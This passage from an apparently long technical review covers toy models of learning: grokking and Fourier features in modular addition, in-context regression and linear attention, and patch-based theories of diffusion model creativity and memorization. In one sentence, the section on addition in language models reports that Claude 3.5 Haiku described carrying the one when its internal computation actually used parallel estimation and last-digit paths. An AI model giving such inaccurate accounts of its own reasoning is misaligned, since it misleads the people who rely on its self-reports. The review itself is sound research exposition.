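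These results show that a network can do modular addition with waves, but not why training finds that solution. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) gave one reason in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They looked for the network with the largest margin, which is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one, for a given overall size of the weights. For two-layer networks with squaring neurons and a width of at least 4(p − 1), they proved that every network with the largest margin has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency in at least one neuron. Other weights can also fit the whole addition table, but with a smaller margin.

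The proof assumes the network is trained on the whole table, and it uses an unusual measure of weight size. It describes the best possible network but not the path training takes. It also predicts 56 frequencies for p = 113, whereas the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five. McCracken and colleagues found that networks no longer use all the frequencies when they have more layers or learn their own representation of the inputs.

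Two studies from 2026 follow the path of training. He and colleagues showed that each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which then compete. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, explained where the frequencies come from. Adding a to every possible b shifts the whole list of answers by a, and a wave that has been shifted is still a wave of the same frequency. As a result, different frequencies barely affect each other early in training if the starting weights are small. In the simplest case, where a frequency has the same strength m in all of a neuron's weights and its phases already match, their equations reduce to

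dm/dt = Cm² − λm

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Without weight decay, the solution is m₀/(1 − Cm₀t), where m₀ is the starting strength. Suppose C = 1 and two frequencies start at 0.010 and 0.009. At t = 99, the first has reached 1.00 and the second only 0.08. In the deep linear networks of the earlier section, two equally strong modes would have kept nearly the same ratio while both were small. Here growth depends on the square of m, so the frequency with a small head start soon dominates the neuron. A frequency whose phases match better at the start also has an advantage.

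With weight decay, m grows only if it starts above a threshold, λ/C. Wang and colleagues studied weight decay by training networks on a table in which 10% of the training labels were random.

| Weight decay λ | Correct training labels | Random training labels | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorized | Not learned |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorized | Learned |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Ignored | Learned |
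| 0.001 | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned |

They also used the method to predict which patterns a network would learn for a different operation, XOR, then found those patterns in experiments. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same concentration on single frequencies and the same matching of phases in a more general version of modular addition.

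Training doesn't always produce a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a lone ReLU neuron trained without weight decay can switch off permanently with its weights spread over all the frequencies. An appendix first drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol proves that a neuron can also stay active and memorize one entry of the table. Both constructions begin with a neuron that responds to only one pair of numbers, which is very unlikely when p is large. The result rules out a universal theorem about single neurons but gives no reason to doubt the usual pattern in wide networks.

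### Explaining the delay

Nanda and colleagues attribute the delay to weight decay. Memorizing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the algorithm does. Once the network fits its training data, the loss has little further effect on the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them, which slowly moves the network towards the algorithm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued similarly that a network with large weights can fit its training examples easily, but has low test loss only when the size of its weights is in a middle range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. The inverse relation between delay and weight decay, mentioned in the first section, also fits this explanation.

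However, some networks grok without weight decay.

| Experiment | Loss | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues, division | Cross-entropy | None | Grokked after nearly a million steps |
| Nanda and colleagues, addition | Cross-entropy | Yes | Grokked after about 10,000 epochs |
| Nanda and colleagues, addition | Cross-entropy | None | Did not grok |
| Gromov, addition | Squared error | None | Grokked |

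In Gromov's network, the weights began to grow as grokking started. The weights in He et al.'s network also kept growing while the test loss fell sharply, even with weight decay. So although weight decay often speeds up grokking, a network can grok without its weights shrinking first.

A second explanation is that training starts lazy, with features that don't suit the task, and becomes rich only after the network has fitted its examples. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a two-layer network that learned a polynomial with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Rescaling the network's output changed how lazy training was, and so controlled the delay before the network generalised. The imbalance between layers that Nam and colleagues link to grokking has a similar effect, because the layer with larger weights hardly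 changes.

Numerical errors can also prevent grokking. Cross-entropy compares the exponentials of the scores, so a network that already gets every training example right can lower its loss just by scaling up its scores. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained without weight decay tend to do this, which delays useful learning. Eventually rounding can stop learning altogether. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^−17 rounds to exactly 1, so once the right answer's score is about 17 higher than the others, the computed loss and gradient are both zero. When the researchers replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without weight decay. When they removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights, networks generalised much sooner.

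Gromov's network could grok without weight decay when that of Nanda and colleagues could not, probably because it was trained with squared error. Squared error penalizes scores that are too large, so they can't grow without limit. For the same reason, numerical errors from very large scores can't explain the delay in Gromov's network. The run by Power and colleagues also grokked without weight decay, even though it used cross-entropy. Nanda and colleagues mention as a possible reason that instabilities in the Adam optimizer can act like weight decay.

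The lazy-to-rich explanation also has an exception. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking in linear regression, which has fixed features and so can't switch from lazy to rich learning. In all these cases, the model can fit its training examples quickly but needs longer to reach a solution that generalizes. Weight decay, slow feature learning and rounding each affect how much longer it needs, and more than one can operate in the same network. The experiments that changed one factor while holding the others fixed are therefore more informative than those that only tracked weights or features during a normal run.

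### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, and some of them seem to use circles too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights and found that they represent a number by its position on several circles and along a straight line, which together form a kind of helix. Positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which suits decimal notation. In the toy model, the frequencies vary from one training run to the next. The line records the number's size, which is needed for ordinary addition because the sums do not wrap around.

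Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced parts of the models' activations with values calculated from the helix, and the models could still add. This is good evidence that the models use the helix, but weaker evidence that they use the Clock algorithm, because the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that the model used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer, and the other worked out its last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the usual school method of carrying the one.

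Finding the last digit is addition mod 10, but Anthropic's researchers describe this path as a lookup table that uses no trigonometry. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's method splits activations into sparse features and so could break a circle into many pieces, each covering a few numbers. The models also differ, and nobody has applied both methods to the same one. The circular representation is therefore the part of the toy model with the best support in language models, and the exact algorithm is less certain.

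There is less reason to expect grokking itself during pre-training. Power et al. and Nanda et al. both found that the delay disappears when the network has enough data. Developers also train a language model on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has little opportunity to memorise all of it before generalising. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) nevertheless reported grokking in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. Scores on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge kept rising after the loss on related training text had levelled off, and this happened at different times for different material.

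This is a much looser sense of the word. The tests differed from the training text, so the gap could partly reflect how long the model took to apply what it had learned to a new format. A closer parallel to the original experiments would be accuracy jumping from chance on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples, long after the model had memorized the latter.

### A known answer for testing new tools

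Researchers know how these networks add, so they can use the networks to test new interpretability methods. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tests a method based on the neural tangent kernel. Lin's networks were not lazy, so the theory behind the kernel did not strictly apply. Lin still computed the kernel from their trained weights, conjecturing that its strongest modes would match the features the networks had learned. Each mode assigns a number to every input, so researchers can compare it directly with a known feature.

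The first test was a two-layer network trained on addition mod 29. Each family of waves has 28 members, a sine and a cosine for each of 14 frequencies. The kernel had two groups of 56 strong modes, each group the size of two families. The first group matched the waves in a and b, and the second matched the waves in a + b and a − b. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the second group scored 26.5 for the a + b waves, compared with 1.8 for random directions. The match with these waves improved fastest around when grokking began.

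The first group existed before training because it follows from how the network receives its inputs. A match with a known feature therefore doesn't prove that the network learned that feature, just as sparse autoencoders can find describable patterns in random networks. The second group is better evidence of learning because its match was poor at the start.

Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 short passages from children's stories. Lin tested whether any of the kernel's top 25 modes in each layer could identify grammatical properties of the next word, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. The kernel did better on 13 of 14 properties than principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. For plural words, the kernel ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 80% of the time,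 compared with 72% for principal component analysis.

These improvements are modest, and Lin did not compare the method with sparse autoencoders, which need more data. The results also showed only correlations. PIRAMID, a research group continuing this work, has since removed the weight directions that correspond to the a + b waves from a network trained on modular addition. Accuracy fell sharply, far more than when the group removed the same number of random directions. This is evidence that the directions play a causal role in the toy network, but the group has not reported the same test on the grammatical features in Gemma.

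## Regression inside a prompt as a model of in-context learning

The networks in the previous section learned to add by changing their weights over thousands of training steps. A large language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", for example, it continues with "dog". This ability, called in-context learning, lets one model do many jobs. Researchers study it with a toy model in which every prompt is a small regression problem.

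### A new rule in every prompt

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer from scratch on prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_query. Each x is a list of 20 random numbers, and each y equals w·x. The list of coefficients w stays the same within a prompt but changes from one prompt to the next. To predict y for x_query, the transformer has to work out w from the examples.

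The network had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and it trained on 32 million prompts. Always answering zero would give an error of 1. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples, the minimum needed to determine 20 unknowns, and 0.0006 after 40. Memorization can't explain this, because even the closest of the 32 million training rules would have given an error of about 0.2.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

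Suppose someone fits w to the N examples in a prompt by gradient descent, starting from w = 0. The loss is the average of ½(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², and its gradient at zero is minus the average of yᵢxᵢ. One step therefore gives

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

prediction = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_query)

An attention layer computes something very similar. It turns each token into three vectors, called a key, a query and a value. It compares the current token's query with every key, then adds up the values, counting those with better matches more heavily. Ordinary attention first passes the matches through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. Linear attention leaves this out:

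output = Σ valueᵢ (keyᵢ · query)

If keyᵢ is xᵢ, the query is x_query and valueᵢ is ηyᵢ/N, the output is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights that produce these keys, queries and values.

Suppose a prompt has the pairs (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the query is 3, and η = 1. The pairs contribute 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 and −2 × (−1 × 3) = 6, which average to 6, the correct prediction for y = 2x. One gradient step is enough here only because x² averages 1. The pairs (2, 4) and (−2, −4) follow the same rule, but each contributes 24, so the prediction is 24 instead of 6. The curvature of the loss is the average of x², which is now 4, so η would have to be ¼ to give 6. A layer with a fixed η therefore works well only for inputs of roughly one size.

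### What training on regression produces

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds such weights by training a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples, each with ten inputs. On 10,000 new tasks, the layer's predictions were almost the same as those from one step of gradient descent at the best fixed η. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the handwritten ones left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

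Theory supports this result. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer can't do better than one step of gradient descent. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training such a layer on unlimited prompts reaches the best available solution. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) reports that, for long prompts, softmax attention trains on this task much as linear attention does.

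However, one step is far less accurate than the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) derives the best solution for a single layer. For D independent inputs of variance 1 and N examples, it is a step with η = 1/(1 + (D + 1)/N). With 20 inputs and 40 examples, η is 0.66 and the remaining error is 0.34, more than 500 times the transformer's error.

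A deeper network could take one step of gradient descent per layer. The two-layer and five-layer linear attention networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained outperformed two and five steps of plain gradient descent, respectively. They closely matched a variant that also shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so that one learning rate suits every direction better. But matching the five-layer network required tuning ten numbers, and averaging the trained and handwritten weights no longer worked. The match was also less close with softmax attention.

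The handwritten weights work only if each x is in the same token as its y, whereas Garg and colleagues put them in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a two-layer network could learn to join them. Its first layer began to copy information between neighbouring tokens, and the loss then fell to that of one gradient step. This worked only when the first layer used softmax.

### The order in which the skill develops

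Zhang and colleagues also worked out how linear attention learns this skill during training. They merged the key and query weights into one matrix, as theorists often do, so the prediction depends on the product of the value weights and the merged matrix. The network trains exactly like a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the averages of yᵢxᵢ multiplied by x_query. Because the network has only one output, the task has a single mode, and the loss plateaus once and then drops suddenly.

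Practical transformers keep the key and query weights separate, so three sets of weights multiply together. With enough heads (attention units working in parallel), this version can compute the same functions as the version with merged key and query weights, but it learns them in stages. In one experiment, the inputs varied along four directions, with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the loss fell in four drops. At each drop, one head aligned with a new direction, starting with the largest-variance one. While the weights are small, the slope that drives their growth is proportional to the square of the variance, so it is 16 times as steep for the first direction as for the last. If training stops after two drops, the network performs regression on its prompt using only the two directions with the largest variance.

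Merging the matrices hides this gradual improvement, even though it doesn't change which functions the network can compute. Zhang and colleagues found the same two patterns when they put the softmax back. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) extends their analysis and shows that, from suitable starting weights, the directions stay fixed and training changes only how strongly the network uses each one.

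Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved a simpler version that trains on a limited set of prompts. They fixed the value weights, which makes the output linear in the remaining weights. Training is then ordinary linear regression, with no plateau. Their formula gives the training and test errors throughout an individual run. If there are half as many prompts as weights, the training loss is flat along at least half of the directions in weight space, so the data can't determine the weights along them.

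### How many training tasks are enough?

Garg and colleagues drew a new rule for every prompt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew a fixed set of rules and trained transformers on prompts that used only those. They wanted to know how many rules a network needs in training before it can handle new ones. In the main experiments, each prompt had up to 16 noisy examples with eight inputs each, and the network had eight layers.

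They compared the network with two ideal methods. The first, a memorizer, averages all the training rules, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt. No method can do better on the training rules. The second, ridge regression, fits a rule to the prompt from scratch and is the best possible method for new rules.

With up to 64 training rules, the network behaved like the memorizer and did badly on new rules. With more rules, it behaved more like ridge regression. The researchers then increased the number of training prompts per rule and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. More prompts moved the network away from ridge regression just below the threshold and closer to it above. The move closer is surprising because, with 32,768 rules, the network had seen each one about 4,000 times, and copying the memorizer would have given a lower training loss.

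A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. Below this threshold, it often approached ridge regression early in training and then moved back towards the memorizer, which is the reverse of grokking. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, set out to explain this transition with a solvable model. They considered a linear attention layer with a very large number of inputs, d, trained on k different rules. They then calculated how much higher its error is on new rules than on the training rules. For noiseless data, with long prompts and plenty of training data, the gap is

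1 − k/d if k is less than d

0 if k is greater than d

With 100 inputs, training on 50 rules leaves a gap of 0.5, and training on more than 100 leaves none. Fewer than d rules can't cover every direction a new rule might take, so the training data contain no information about some directions.

The theory also predicts how many training prompts the layer needs. The layer has about d² adjustable weights, so its error peaks when there are about d² prompts. This is the double descent of linear regression, with d² in place of the number of weights P. Lu and colleagues tested the prediction on nonlinear transformers by finding the largest number of prompts a network could fit. This number grew as d^2.13 with two blocks and d^2.08 with three, close to the predicted square, but only as d^1.66 for softmax attention alone. Lu and colleagues don't expect to see the peak in large language models, which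 are trained on most of their text only once.

Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, as in the solvable model. But for eight inputs, the formula predicts a transition at eight rules, at least 2,000 times fewer than they measured. Part of the difference is that one threshold marks where the gap closes and the other marks where extra data start to help with new rules. Capacity probably matters too, because a large transformer can memorize far more rules than one linear layer can, and Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their small network raised its threshold. The solvable model therefore explains why there is a transition, but can't predict where it will occur in a particular transformer. Applying either threshold to language models would also require counting the tasks in a body of text, and Raventós and colleagues acknowledge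 that it is unclear how to do this.

### Do language models do this?

Researchers have suggested that language models also learn from their prompts by gradient descent. People debating this often treat three claims as one, although the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Claim | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer can perform gradient descent on its prompt | Explicit weights that do so | Proved for linear attention |
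| Training on regression produces this algorithm | Trained weights match the explicit ones | Strong for one linear layer, partial for deep networks |
| Training on text produces it | Similarities between prompting and fine-tuning | Weak and disputed |

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that researchers were using evidence for the first two claims to support the third. They pointed out that even for regression, Akyürek and colleagues had found behaviour like gradient descent only in small transformers, while larger ones behaved more like exact least squares.

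They then tested the claim about text on LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it up to eight labelled examples from each of four language tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, fine-tuned copies of it on the same examples, and compared the results.

- **Order:** The order of the examples makes no difference to full-batch gradient descent. When the researchers put eight examples in ten different orders, the prompted model's predictions varied substantially. They also varied more than those of models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam.
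- **Predicted words:** The ten likeliest next words differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders.
- **Accuracy:** Fine-tuning on eight news stories gave 42% accuracy, and on 512 it gave 69%. Prompting reached a comparable level with far fewer examples.
- **Weights:** In a model of LLaMA's size, the handwritten key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer values near zero.

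These results are good evidence against Dai and colleagues' proposal that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the network performs gradient descent on a small model represented inside it. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this second process by fine-tuning only the value weights of a single layer, but acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible part of the network. Their fine-tuning also ran for 200 passes through the examples, whereas in the theory each layer takes one step. The comparison of zeros is weak evidence, because rotating the coordinates a network uses can fill in the zeros without changing what it computes.

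Other researchers have questioned the evidence for the claim. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained models, which can't learn from a prompt, scored about as high as trained ones on measures of similarity between prompting and fine-tuning. It also pointed out that in ordinary gradient descent, the update to an early layer depends on the layers after it, but when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. A version of gradient descent with the same restriction resembled prompting more closely.

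*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that the handwritten weights depend on linear attention, regression tasks and a special token format. It shows instead that the output of a softmax attention layer equals the prediction of a trained linear model with transformed inputs. This broadens what counts as gradient descent, but such an equivalence doesn't show that a language model has learned a useful way to fit its examples.

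Recent work has mostly made the artificial setting more realistic. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied softmax attention with several heads and concluded that the ability to learn in context comes from the architecture and the data together. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may classify examples in a prompt by gradient descent with a kernel, as in kernel regression. Like Bai and Huang's solution, these studies strengthen the case that training on suitable tasks can produce such algorithms, but they don't show that training on text does.

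A rival explanation is that the examples mainly help a language model identify a task it already learned in training. Shen and colleagues consider this possible, and it would explain why a few examples in a prompt can work as well as hundreds used for fine-tuning. The regression model allows for both explanations, since a network trained on few rules selects from the rules it was trained on, while one trained on many can fit a new rule. A language model might draw on a learned task when translating French and do something closer to fitting a new rule when given an invented code.

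## An analytic model of how diffusion models make new images

Most of the toy models so far predict a summary of a network's behaviour, such as its loss or accuracy. For small diffusion models, a type of network that generates images, researchers have a formula that predicts the individual images fairly closely.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. To train one, developers take an image x, add random noise to every pixel, and train a network to estimate x from the result:

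y = x + σε

Here ε is random noise of typical size 1, and σ sets its strength. (Most models also shrink x as the noise grows, which only adds scale factors to the formulas below.) The loss is the squared error of the estimate, averaged over noise levels from barely visible to overwhelming. To generate an image, the computer starts from pure noise. It uses the network to estimate the clean image, moves the noisy image slightly towards that estimate, and repeats these two steps at steadily lower noise levels.

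### Why perfect training would only produce copies

The best possible estimate has an exact formula. It is a weighted average of the training images xᵢ:

D(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights add up to 1, and wᵢ is the probability that y is a noisy version of training image i. Suppose the training set contains two single-pixel images, one black (−1) and one white (+1). If the noisy pixel is 0.2, the white image has a weight of 60% when σ = 1 and more than 99.99% when σ = 0.2. Moving the pixel towards white also raises the white image's weight at the next step, so the process ends at an exact copy of a training image.

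A diffusion model that solved its training problem perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images. Trained models usually produce new images, so they must fall short of the perfect solution in a useful way.

### Building images from patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attributed this to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. One is locality, meaning each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels. The other is translation equivariance, meaning shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

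They then derived the best denoiser that has both properties. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding P × P patch of the noisy image with every patch of that size in the training set. Its estimate for the pixel is an average of those training patches' central pixels, weighted by the same formula as before. Because each pixel has its own weights, different parts of the picture can end up matching patches from different training images.

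| Restriction on the denoiser | What it can generate |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Treats all positions alike | Training images shifted to any position |
| Uses small patches | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches from any position |

Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, each pixel ends up equal to the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. In their simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white image, and the patches are 3 × 3 pixels. Every training patch is all black or all white, so each pixel in a finished image must have the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch around it.

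| White shape on a black background | White pixels in the patch around a white pixel | Can it appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 1 of 9 | No |
| Stripe one pixel wide | 3 of 9 | No |
| Square | 4 of 9 at the corners | No |
| Stripe two pixels wide | 6 of 9 | Yes |

Two training images thus allow a huge number of new ones. On a 32 × 32 grid whose edges wrap around, about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes satisfy the rule, as do many other shapes.

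*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to models in which each pixel takes one of a fixed set of values, and explains the benefit by counting. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible 32 × 32 black-and-white images but only 512 possible 3 × 3 patches, so a small training set can cover a far larger share of the patches than of the images.

### Comparing the formula with trained networks

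The formula needs a patch size P. In trained networks, the area that influences a pixel shrinks as the noise falls, so Kamb and Ganguli chose the patch size at each noise level that made the formula's output best match the network's. By the last few steps, the patch size was 3 × 3. They had no way to predict these sizes in advance.

Kamb and Ganguli tested two architectures on four sets of small images. One was a simple ResNet, in which each output pixel can depend on at most a 17 × 17 area. The other was a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, so each output pixel can depend on the whole image. They gave the formula and the network the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r², which is 1 for a perfect match. "Copying" refers to the unrestricted denoiser, which reproduces training images.

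| Images | ResNet, patch formula | ResNet, copying | U-Net, patch formula | U-Net, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The version that keeps patches in their original positions best matched the U-Net trained on faces. This makes sense because eyes and mouths are in nearly the same place in every photograph, and a U-Net can use the whole image to determine each pixel's position.

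The agreement depends somewhat on how many steps the networks take to remove the noise. These results are for 150 steps. When the networks took 20 steps, the same number as the formula, the U-Nets' scores fell to between 0.81 and 0.91, and Kamb and Ganguli could not explain why. The test is still demanding, because the formula had to match individual pictures and the researchers adjusted only the patch size.

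The formula also reproduces a familiar kind of mistake. The networks trained on images of clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the formula did too when given the same noise. In the later steps the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether a leg forms in one place does not depend on how many are forming elsewhere.

The match is weaker for networks with self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. For a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying. In the largest group of examples, the network seemed to have formed a recognizable object from the formula's mosaic. The theory doesn't explain how attention does this.

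### Does locality come from the network or the data?

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar patch-based account and finds the same preference for local information in a variety of architectures, which is hard to explain if convolution is the cause. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this preference comes from correlations between pixels in the training images.

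The argument starts from the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser. It splits images into principal components, which are patterns of pixels that vary together, and multiplies each component by v/(v + σ²), where v is the component's variance and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. When σ² is 1, the best estimate of the first pixel is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. When σ² is 0.01, these weights are 0.95 and 0.04. A pixel uncorrelated with both would get no weight. The filter is therefore local, and becomes more so as the noise falls, without any restriction on the architecture.

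Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each input pixel affects a given output pixel in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a transformer had similar patterns of influence, and both patterns resembled that of the Wiener filter, even though a transformer's attention can reach the whole image. On centred photographs of faces, the patterns were not local and depended on the pixel's position. For example, input pixels in one eye affected output pixels in the other.

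The researchers then tested whether changing the data would change the network's pattern of influence. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, so that the pixels inside the W varied together. A U-Net trained on these images developed a W-shaped pattern of influence. This is strong evidence that a U-Net learns its locality from the data, but weaker evidence about the small ResNet, whose architecture prevents it from using anything beyond 17 × 17 pixels.

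Finally, they replaced the square patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with regions calculated from the correlations in the data, and compared several formulas with a trained U-Net.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Regions calculated from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
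| Same network trained from different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

These figures are not comparable with those in the earlier table, because they are average r² values for a different network and this version of r² can be negative. The new formula did best on all three datasets without using any measurements from a trained network. But it still required choosing a cutoff for which pixels to include, and the cutoff used for MNIST was lower. On MNIST the formula also scored far below a second trained network, so correlations between pairs of pixels leave out much of what these networks learn.

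*Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) builds on this explanation with a new training method. The method uses masking to suppress excessive correlations in small datasets, which changes the locality.

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained variations of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and generated images from the same noise.

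| Change to the U-Net | Images it generated |
|---|---|
| Standard version, which shrinks the image three times | New, fairly realistic faces |
| Shrinks it four times, so each pixel depends on a larger area | Mostly copies of training images |
| Shrinks it twice, so each pixel depends on a smaller area | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels (filters per layer) | Blurred faces |
| Edges that wrap around | Faces with features out of position |

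The data were identical in every case, so data statistics alone can't explain the differences. Locality can't either, because the standard network and the last two versions in the table can all draw on areas of the same size. Levine and Weiss also trained fully connected networks, which have no built-in locality. One with 1,000 hidden neurons copied its training images, but those with 500 and 100 did not.

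This is a good objection to any single-factor explanation, but the two accounts are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Kamb and Ganguli show that locality is enough to predict many of the images. Lukoianov and colleagues explain why a network that could use the whole picture often doesn't, and they accept that architecture affects image quality. Most plausibly, the architecture limits which pixels a network can use, and the data determine which of those are worth using.

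### When memorization begins

The length of training matters too, because a network that can memorize its training images may not have trained long enough to do so. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* with a solvable model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values. Training it is linear regression with fixed features, so the strength of each mode determines how fast the network learns it.

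When the network has many more weights p than training examples n, the modes that affect the loss form two widely separated groups. The strong modes capture the overall distribution of the data, and the time needed to learn them doesn't depend on n. The weak modes capture details of particular training examples. The weakest of these have a strength roughly proportional to p/n, and their learning time is proportional to p divided by that strength, so memorization should take a time proportional to n.

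Bonnaire and colleagues found the same pattern in U-Nets with 4 million weights, trained on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. They counted a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Memorized images began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. Stopping training between these two points produces good new images. By the same figures, with fewer than about 330 training images, memorized images would start to appear before quality levelled off.

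Memorization took a time proportional to the training set size n even when the researchers used every training image at every step. This ruled out the explanation that memorization takes longer with a larger training set only because each image comes up less often. Wider networks, with up to 16 million weights, learned to generate images and began to memorize sooner, with both times inversely proportional to width.

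The paper presents the experiments before the theory, so this is better described as a quantitative match than as a prediction confirmed later. The solvable model matches how the time grows with n, but it can't give the number of steps for a U-Net. Most of the experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas developers usually train diffusion models with Adam. With Adam, the researchers found the same two stages on artificial data, but after far fewer steps.

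These results complicate the dispute over locality. Kamb and Ganguli trained their U-Nets, which could in principle use the whole image, for only 300 passes through the data. Some may have produced new images partly because training ended before they could memorize the training images.

### From small models to text-guided systems

All these tests used small networks and images no more than 64 pixels wide. Some of Kamb and Ganguli's models generated images without any instructions. Those for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST took an image category as input, but none of the models took a written description.

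Large text-guided systems differ in ways that matter to the theory. They use attention, and the patch formula already works less well for models with attention on CIFAR-10. Many also remove noise from a compressed representation of the image instead of from its pixels, so a patch would no longer be a small piece of a picture. The formula also doesn't describe how the words of a prompt determine which objects appear or how those objects fit together.

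Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images, so the question of memorization does apply to commercial systems. Their rule suggests that more training images should delay such copying, but it treats all the images alike. Applying it to a commercial system would require testing whether the delay still grows in proportion to n when the images have captions and some appear many times in the training data.

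## Whether toy models can support a first-principles science

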